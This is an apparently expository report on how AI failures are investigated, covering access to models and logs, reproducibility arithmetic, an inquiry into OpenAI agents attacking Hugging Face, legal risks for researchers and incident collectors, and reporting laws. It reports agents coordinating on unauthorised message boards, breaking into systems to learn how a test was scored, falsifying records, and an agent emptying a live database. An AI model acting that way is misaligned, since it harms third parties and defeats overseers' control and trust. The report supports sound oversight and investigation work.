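An investigator can take no money from a developer and still depend on it. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not threaten to withhold a fee if it disliked the findings. But OpenAI chose the investigator and held the records METR needed, and the resulting report covered only one week of events. An investigator that hopes for access to the next incident may also hesitate to offend the company that grants it.

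## How much can outsiders see of a model and its records?

Most outsiders who look into an AI failure see only what the people involved have published. Some can test the model themselves, and a very few can read the developer's logs or question its staff. More access usually allows better answers, but even an investigator inside the company may be unable to rerun the model that failed, as happened in 2026 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

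### Six levels of access

| Access | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| News accounts | Who alleges a failure, and how the company responded | The technical cause |
| A user's own transcript | What the model wrote or did in one case | Whether it happens to other users |
| The public product | Whether the failure still occurs, and roughly how often | Whether the fault lies in the model or the software around it |
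| A research interface | How the failure rate varies with version, settings and safeguards | What happened in the original case |
| Internal logs | What happened, in what order and to how many users | What staff knew at the time |
| Staff and premises | How the company compiled its logs, and why staff acted as they did | Anything the company refuses to discuss |

Bruno Lemos lost a database to GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The press articles establish that Lemos blamed the agent, and a full transcript could show the command that the agent ran. Anyone with access to Codex could connect it to a dummy database and see whether the agent empties that too. With a research interface, which offers more control than the ordinary product, they could run the same task hundreds of times on one fixed version of the model, with certain safeguards on or off. But they would probably need OpenAI's logs to find out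 how many other customers lost a database this way.

The victim of a failure may also hold good records. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those records could show what the agents did to Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI held the records of why they did it.

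Public traces can also raise suspicions that only a developer can confirm. In another 2026 incident, AI agents took over parts of a German wiki. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. The Next Web called this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because anyone can choose such a name and Azure has many other customers. The pattern of edits was better evidence that agents were coordinating, but it did not identify their owner. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI.

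### Why a failure can be hard to repeat

Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, a failure can be as hard to repeat as a fix is to check. With an agent, a small difference in an early step can change everything that follows. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A tester needs 69 runs for a 50% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. A 95% chance takes 299 runs. Rarer failures take many more runs.

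| Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 50% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

A researcher who tries a user's prompt 20 times without a failure has learned little, since a failure that occurs in 1% of runs would not appear in about 82% of such tests. Rare failures still matter in a popular product. At a million runs a day, a failure rate of 0.01% means 100 failures daily.

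Seeing a failure once proves that it can happen but gives little information about how often it does. If a failure occurs in one of 69 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 0.04% to 7.8%. A developer and a critic could both cite that result for rates that differ by a factor of about 200.

The arithmetic also holds only if the tester has recreated the conditions that matter. Lemos's loss depended on a test setting that pointed to a live database, so no number of runs without that setting would reproduce it. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents exchanging messages, so someone testing one agent at a time would probably never see anything like it.

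A developer may change a model while an outsider is still testing it. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs to look for a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, and the developer quietly fixes the fault after the first 100. Those 100 runs had only a 63% chance of catching the failure, and the other 199 tested a different system. If the tester sees no failures, the cause could be the fix, bad luck or a test that lacked a condition needed to trigger the failure. Logs from the original event avoid this problem because they record what happened even if it never happens again.

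### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case of outsiders seeing a developer's records is METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, carried out at OpenAI's request. The three investigators set out their terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

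OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the material reviewed dated from 7 July onwards. That period left out two things OpenAI had already disclosed. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

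On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in a draft report that this set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, so the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

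To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They could do this only because OpenAI agreed to provide more data, and few outside investigators have been able to make such a check. They also corrected mistakes during the extra visits. They learned on the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was an agent's name.

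The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times. They could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what these agents had done but not test how often they would do it again.

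METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. A statement at the front says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI commented on emphasis and tone as well, and the investigators made some changes in response.

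### The limits that the investigators state

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack, for most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could.

The investigators found serious mistakes in the AI's work. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They warned that relying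 on AI could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

Reading only a hand-picked sample of 50 transcripts would have been more reliable line by line, but it could not have supported an estimate of how many agents joined the attack.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the investigators believed they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. At least 96 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

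### Could an inquiry on these terms be independent?

Critics argue that OpenAI kept too much control. It chose the investigators, the dates and the first set of transcripts. It could also redact the report, and it can decline to invite the same people again. Common Dreams quoted two critics, Arnold and Llerena, who wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify such limits. Khlaaf pointed out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose owners also care about their intellectual property.

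METR relies on good relations with developers, and the investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This concern affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

The inquiry did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, a question that has since become more important. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). Fortune reported that Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, had already complained that OpenAI would not answer when asked whether it knew of similar cases. The only hint of a pattern in the investigators' report comes from several OpenAI researchers, who told the investigators that these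 models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

The best reply to the critics is that the inquiry established facts OpenAI had not published. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also corrected the accepted explanation for the attack. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The agents' recorded reasoning showed that they could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

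OpenAI's own 37-page report contained much less of this. It left out the instructions that staff had given the agents, which the outside report at least described in general terms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew, but the outside report astonished him (thezvi, 2026, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*).

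The critics are right that this was not independent in aviation's sense of the word. But OpenAI's control is a better reason to doubt what the report leaves out than what it includes. OpenAI had no obvious reason to want the public to read that 700 of its agents had joined an attack, so its power to redact that finding makes it more credible, if anything. Readers can't conclude much from the absence of a worse finding, because OpenAI could have redacted one.

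The terms were also better than some that METR had accepted before. In 2025 it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released the model for anyone to download. METR (2025) says that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post about the review to OpenAI for approval.

### Who can demand the records?

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body like the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The NTSB decides for itself how far to take an investigation. It can subpoena documents and testimony, and aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and records. Manufacturers and airlines usually take part, because they know the equipment best, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board decides on the probable cause. The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations.

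An investigator with such powers could have demanded the transcripts from May and June 2026, interviewed people OpenAI had not put forward, and required OpenAI to keep the main model available for tests. It would still have had millions of pages of text to review and a shortage of people who could understand them, which is presumably why Arnold and Llerena want the new body to work with outside experts such as METR.

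A coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation into the OpenAI security incident (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). State laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report some incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that they do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. Draft EU rules go further and would let the European Commission examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the systems it runs on, with the same access as the developer's own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the draft.

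Evaluators have tried to set conditions for voluntary access. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI models, published AEF-1, a standard for "minimum operating conditions" in independent evaluations. It includes a check on employment ties and requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the company they are evaluating owns any part of them.

AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its conditions can refuse to take part. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, also finds gaps in its rules. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Most relevant here, Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators. Conflict-of-interest rules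 can't easily fix this while developers decide who gets access.

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings, and that developers should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them. It also calls for each developer to admit several evaluator organisations and let them publish the terms of their access.

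The Hugging Face inquiry would meet some of these conditions, such as openness about access. But full editorial control is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's right to redact non-public information. Some redaction is reasonable when a report could reveal an unfixed security flaw. A neutral third party, rather than the company under investigation, could make the final decision about which redactions are justified.

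METR published its own proposal on 28 July, one day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The proposal deals more with what investigators need to see. According to The Decoder's summary, developers would routinely log every serious case of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review in-depth investigations of the worst cases. METR had already documented 44 incidents of this kind across the major developers.

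The investigators would ask what happened and how training had produced the behaviour. METR wants them to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, developers would also remove part of the training data to test whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

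Six of the seven questions in the Hugging Face inquiry resembled ones in METR's proposal. The inquiry left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether there had been similar incidents. These three questions matter most for preventing another attack. Answering the first two properly would probably require running the model that OpenAI had locked away.

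The NTSB's main advantage is its power to compel cooperation. METR has worked out more fully which evidence would explain an AI agent's behaviour, and AEF-1 covers the evaluator's conduct. An investigator with all three would be much stronger than one with any of them alone, but only a law can grant the power to compel cooperation.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so outsiders can run and study their own copies. A researcher can keep one version indefinitely, run it as many times as they like, change its settings, remove its safeguards and examine its internal calculations. After OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, for example, anyone with enough computing power could run experiments like those METR had reviewed under a nondisclosure agreement.

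No one has a central record of what people do with copies of a downloadable model. If a copy deletes a company's database, the only transcript may be on that company's computer, if the company kept one, and the developer may never learn of the failure. A cloud company that hosts the model may have some logs, but only for its own customers. Download counts do not show how often anyone uses a copy. Researchers can therefore test how often the model fails, but they lack the records to measure how often it has failed in use.

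People often retrain open-weight models or connect them to new tools, which makes failures harder to investigate. An investigator who tests the original model may find nothing wrong because the fault came from a later change, and the person who made that change may be impossible to trace.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, conclude that incident reporting should extend along the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a model. They cite a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto in which researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs to hand over, and investigators would have to gather evidence from the infected machines.

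## What legal risks do collectors and reporters run?

People who test AI models for flaws can lose their accounts and occasionally risk a lawsuit or a criminal charge. Collectors face different risks because they publish accusations about companies and may hold personal data, the identities of confidential sources and details of unfixed flaws. AI developers seem to have rarely sued either group, so the most informative court cases involve a car maker, a social media company and an anonymity network.

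### Terms of service and account bans

The researcher who found a jailbreak that works on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would probably write a script that sends the prompt hundreds of times to measure how often it works. Longpre and Appel point out that a developer's terms may prohibit "automatic data collection". The prompt itself probably also breaks a rule about what users may ask for.

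The most likely penalty is a ban, since a company can close an account without going to court. The image-generator company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was collecting outputs that closely resembled film frames. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that AI companies often suspend researchers who report flaws. It describes an assessment of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. A banned researcher can't check whether the company has fixed the flaw.

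A company could also sue for breach of contract, but it would normally have to show that the breach caused a loss. The computing cost of a few hundred prompts is small. Bad publicity could cost the company far more, but a court may not let it recover that loss.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has been given. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue if they have lost enough, usually at least $5,000 in a year.

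Courts have long disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms makes access unauthorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use that database. The court did not decide whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can limit access. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that academics would not commit a crime under the act by opening fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination, even though the sites' terms forbade it. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

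A case against an ordinary jailbreak under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) looks weak, since the user is allowed to send prompts to the model and does not get into anyone else's files. Tricking an AI agent into handing over another customer's data would be riskier, even if done to report the flaw. Developers may also describe prompting as hacking. In a 2024 filing in its copyright dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products with deceptive prompts, although the company did not sue under the CFAA.

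In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the department will also decline most cases where someone has only exceeded the access a contract allows.

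Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy does not affect private lawsuits or state laws. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told SC Media that the policy was no substitute for reforming the act. Crocker objected to the word "solely", which leaves it unclear whether the policy covers researchers who also want money or credit. The policy might not cover someone who tests whether a recruiting tool discriminates, because discrimination is not usually a security flaw. HackerOne has urged the department to extend the policy to AI research, as Cohen and Sherrets report.

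### The Copyright Office's decision on AI research

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act. If it counted a researcher's 300 jailbreak attempts as 300 acts, the researcher could owe between $60,000 and $750,000.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another to study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output from generative AI. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) records opponents' objections that the wording was broad enough to cover Blu-ray players, that the researchers had not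 explained which technical measures they needed to bypass, and that the technology was too new for an exemption.

The Librarian refused the exemption on the advice of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. She concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from section 1201 would not help. She was largely right about bans, because an exemption can't make a company keep a researcher's account open.

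The Copyright Office's reasoning was more useful to researchers than the outcome. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office said that three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and bypassing limits on how fast a user can send requests. A group the centre works with had asked for this clarification, so the centre is not a neutral observer.

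A court could still disagree with the Copyright Office. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration thought that certain prompts could fall under section 1201 and supported an exemption. Breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security is probably still illegal. The clarification also doesn't affect the CFAA or a company's terms, so opening a new account after a ban may still breach the contract.

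The next round has begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says the office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, so the security research exemption should continue until October 2030. In 2024, the Librarian and the Copyright Office said that AI research deserved Congress's attention because a process designed for copyright was a poor way to settle the issue.

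### Evidence that is illegal to possess

If an image generator produces sexual images of children, saving them as evidence can be a crime. US federal law bans possession of such images if they show an identifiable child or are indistinguishable from photographs of a real one, and it has no general exception for researchers. Someone who has fewer than three images has a narrow defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police. The law is less settled for images of wholly invented children. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that the constitution protected a man's private possession of obscene AI-made images at home, and prosecutors appealed.

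British law also covers realistic computer-made images, and generating one can count as "making" it, a more serious offence than possession. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised testers, such as developers and child protection groups, check whether models can produce this material.

These laws prevent researchers from gathering the kind of evidence that is most useful for reporting other flaws. A researcher who reports "30 successes in 100 attempts" at producing such images may be confessing to 30 crimes. The safer course is to stop, keep no copy and contact the authorities. In the United States, reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

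When Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, only the AI Incident Database offered guidance on illegal content, though Google had a separate channel for reporting it. Someone who attached an illegal image to one of the other forms might commit a second offence by sending it, and the collector would then possess it too.

### Company promises not to sue

A developer can reduce the risk by promising not to sue researchers who follow its rules. Longpre and Appel want developers to keep such a promise unless there is evidence that a researcher broke those rules.

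HackerOne published standard terms for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it and partly waive conflicting terms of service (HackerOne, 2026). The company also agrees to support a researcher if a third party sues over the authorised work. The terms are broader than the Justice Department's policy because they cover tests of a model's behaviour as well as security flaws.

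However, each company has to choose to adopt the AI terms. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that new programmes get only its older security terms by default. Adopting the AI terms doesn't change which products or flaws a programme accepts. The same guidance says a company should not be the sole judge of good faith or withdraw protection retroactively.

A promise binds only the company that makes it. If the researcher tries the jailbreak on a bank's chatbot built on Claude, Anthropic's permission does not stop the bank from suing. No company's promise binds a prosecutor, or a customer whose data the researcher exposed. GitHub partly addresses this problem by sharing a report's details with another affected company only after that company has agreed not to take legal action against the researcher.

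These promises are of little help to a catalogue, because its legal exposure comes from what it publishes rather than from testing.

### Defamation and the cost of a long case

Someone who repeats a false allegation can be as liable as the person who first made it. Words such as "reportedly" are not a complete defence. In the US, a law known as Section 230 protects a website from liability for what its users write, but not for summaries written by its staff.

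American law protects publishers more than most countries' laws do. A prominent company usually has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about it. But even a publisher that never pays damages can spend years in court, as Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, did in *Suzuki v. Consumers Union*.

In 1988 Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "not acceptable" because it tipped up during sharp turns in a test. Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine mentioned the test again in an anniversary issue. A judge dismissed the case in 2000, but an appeals court revived it two years later. Testers had modified the magazine's usual course after the Samurai performed well on it, and the court thought a jury could conclude that they had rigged the test. Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, asked the Supreme Court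 to intervene, without success. When the two sides settled in 2004, Consumers Union paid nothing and retracted nothing, but agreed to clarify that it had not meant the Samurai rolled over easily in routine driving.

People who look for flaws in AI models routinely change a test until something fails. A researcher may try 50 wordings of a prompt before one causes a failure. A collector that publishes only that wording could face the accusation that Suzuki made against Consumers Union, so it should also report the number of attempts and why the tester changed the prompt. The testers' private remarks also became evidence against Consumers Union, and a collector should expect its staff's messages to be used the same way.

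### Suits over research methods

A company can also sue over how a critic gathered evidence, without having to prove that the criticism was false. In July 2023 X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported that X left hateful posts online. X Corp. alleged that the centre had broken X's terms by collecting posts automatically, and had violated the CFAA by using a borrowed login to get data about X from the analytics company Brandwatch.

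X wanted tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X could not recover its losses through a contract claim because the advertisers had left over what the centre published. The CFAA claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technical damage the act requires. X appealed.

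If an AI developer sued a collector for sending too many automated prompts, the ruling would help the collector. But it comes from one trial court, and it depended partly on California's law against SLAPPs ("strategic lawsuits against public participation"), or suits meant to silence critics. Such laws let a judge dismiss a weak case early and make the company pay the critic's legal costs. In 2003, the retailer Sharper Image sued Consumers Union over reviews of an air purifier. A judge dismissed the case under the same law in 2004, and Sharper Image paid $525,000 towards Consumers Union's costs.

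A company can sometimes avoid such a law by suing elsewhere. X sued another critic, Media Matters, in a federal court in Texas, where judges do not apply the state's anti-SLAPP law. Media Matters laid off more than a dozen staff in 2024 while fighting X and other opponents. For a collector with a few employees, where a company sues could matter more than the strength of its case.

### Subpoenas for sources

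A court can order a collector to hand over its records even if nobody has accused the collector of wrongdoing. In 2014, researchers in Carnegie Mellon's CERT division, which includes CERT/CC, were working on ways to identify users of Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses. A judge confirmed in 2016 that federal investigators had subpoenaed the results and used them to find Brian Farrell, who helped run an online drug market. The university said it sometimes received subpoenas for information about its research and complied with lawful ones.

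The subpoena showed that investigators could demand sensitive information from an institution whose work depended on trust. However, it did not cover flaw reports, and no one had promised Farrell confidentiality.

An explicit promise of confidentiality may not be enough either. Boston College interviewed former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep their accounts secret until they died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed the recordings on behalf of British police, and the college eventually had to surrender material from 11 interviews.

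Companies can use subpoenas as well. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits during its litigation with Elon Musk over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, one of the non-profits, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees it had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company had reason to ask whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics.

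These subpoenas are only indirect evidence of the risk to collectors. Most of the recipients were campaigning on policy rather than gathering reports of failures, and the lawsuit concerned OpenAI's structure rather than its products. Still, a developer facing a lawsuit over a chatbot could subpoena a collector's correspondence with former employees. Even if a judge narrowed the request, the collector would have to pay a lawyer. Johnston also said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project after the subpoena.

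Most US states let journalists protect their sources to some extent, but no federal law does, and a court might not treat the editor of an incident database as a journalist. Collectors can avoid the problem by not keeping names, as NASA does with ordinary reports. Those that need names for health research can apply to the US National Institutes of Health for a certificate of confidentiality, which lets researchers refuse most demands for information that would identify participants. This could suit a university that studies delusions linked to chatbots.

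### Personal data and unfixed flaws

Chat transcripts often contain medical details, and privacy law may restrict what a collector does with them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans most uses of health data without explicit consent or another specific legal basis, and the UK has similar rules. Consent is a particular problem for bodies that hear from families, such as the Human Line Project. A mother who has copied her adult son's conversations with a chatbot usually cannot consent on his behalf. Exceptions for journalism and research vary between countries.

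The US has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Its main health privacy law applies to hospitals and insurers, among others, but usually not to a non-profit that receives a transcript from a user.

Flaw reports need protection even if they contain no personal data. In 2015 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had got into its private list of bugs and seen 53 severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of them to attack Firefox users. No general US law sets a security standard for bodies holding such lists, but people harmed by a leak might sue for negligence. A collector can reduce the risk by deleting details once every affected developer has them, although it would then have less evidence if a developer disputed the report.

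The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a US law from 2015, protects organisations from liability when they share information for cybersecurity purposes. It does not clearly protect a collector that shares reports of discrimination or bad medical advice. The protection is due to lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for people who research and report security flaws.

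### What the law protects in the US, the EU and the UK

| | Good-faith testing | Suits against critics | Employees who report dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Federal charging policy, but no general defence in the CFAA | Anti-SLAPP laws in most states | Varies by state and type of danger |
| EU | Varies by country | Cross-border cases | Breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 |
| UK | No general defence in the hacking law | Cases about economic crime | Legal breaches and dangers to health or safety |

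Campaigners have argued since January 2020 that Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 could criminalise security professionals, according to Computer Weekly. The government announced a rewrite of the Act in May 2026, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. But Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the legal defence that researchers had hoped for. A separate amendment would require ministers to report on whether such a defence is needed, but a House of Lords committee had not reached it by early September.

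In the EU, Belgium has allowed good-faith security testing since 2023 if the researcher meets certain conditions, such as reporting promptly. Latvia consulted on its own version in August 2026. *Policy Pulse* criticised the draft because protection depended on the effects of the research rather than the researcher's intent. A careful researcher who caused an unexpected fault could therefore lose protection. This would be a serious weakness for AI testing, because nobody can fully predict what an agent will do.

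EU countries had until May 2026 to write into national law a directive against SLAPPs, lawsuits meant to silence public criticism. It lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded cases early and make the claimant pay the legal costs, but it applies only to cases with a cross-border element. A critic in a purely French dispute with a developer would be protected only if French law went further. In England, a company that sues for defamation must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss, which rules out some weak cases. But the losing side usually pays most of the winner's legal costs, so a small collector may prefer to withdraw a report rather than risk a trial.

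Whistleblower laws protect employees, not users or outside researchers, and the protection often depends on whom the employee tells. California has long protected workers who report that their employer is breaking the law. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold argued that whistleblowers also needed protection when they disclosed a threat to public safety that involved no violation of law or company policy.

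California partly did this in a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who manage the most serious safety risks at developers of the largest models, if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection does not cover reports to journalists or independent collectors, or most of the failures in incident catalogues, which are far from catastrophic.

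The EU's rules are more useful to collectors because they let an employee go public if the authorities have not acted on a report within a set time, usually three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. British workers can also make wider disclosures under strict conditions, including that they do not act for personal gain. An engineer in California with evidence that a model is dangerous is legally safer taking that evidence to the attorney general than to the AI Incident Database.

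## Do mandatory reports to governments replace independent collectors?

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to report their worst failures to the state. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027, and the EU already has a similar rule. Governments can demand evidence that independent collectors can only request, but the American laws cover too few kinds of failure to make those collectors unnecessary. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found at the end of November that no case of an AI agent escaping its limits had clearly met the definition in those laws.

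### Who must report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. The company must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
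- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

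The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same threshold and four categories as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. A failure that falls outside California's definition will therefore usually fall outside the other two as well.

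The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. *Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Article 73* covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, regardless of how much computing power went into them.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What becomes public |
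|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same developers | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours from such a belief | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2029 |
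| EU, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports |
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | No duty to publish reports |

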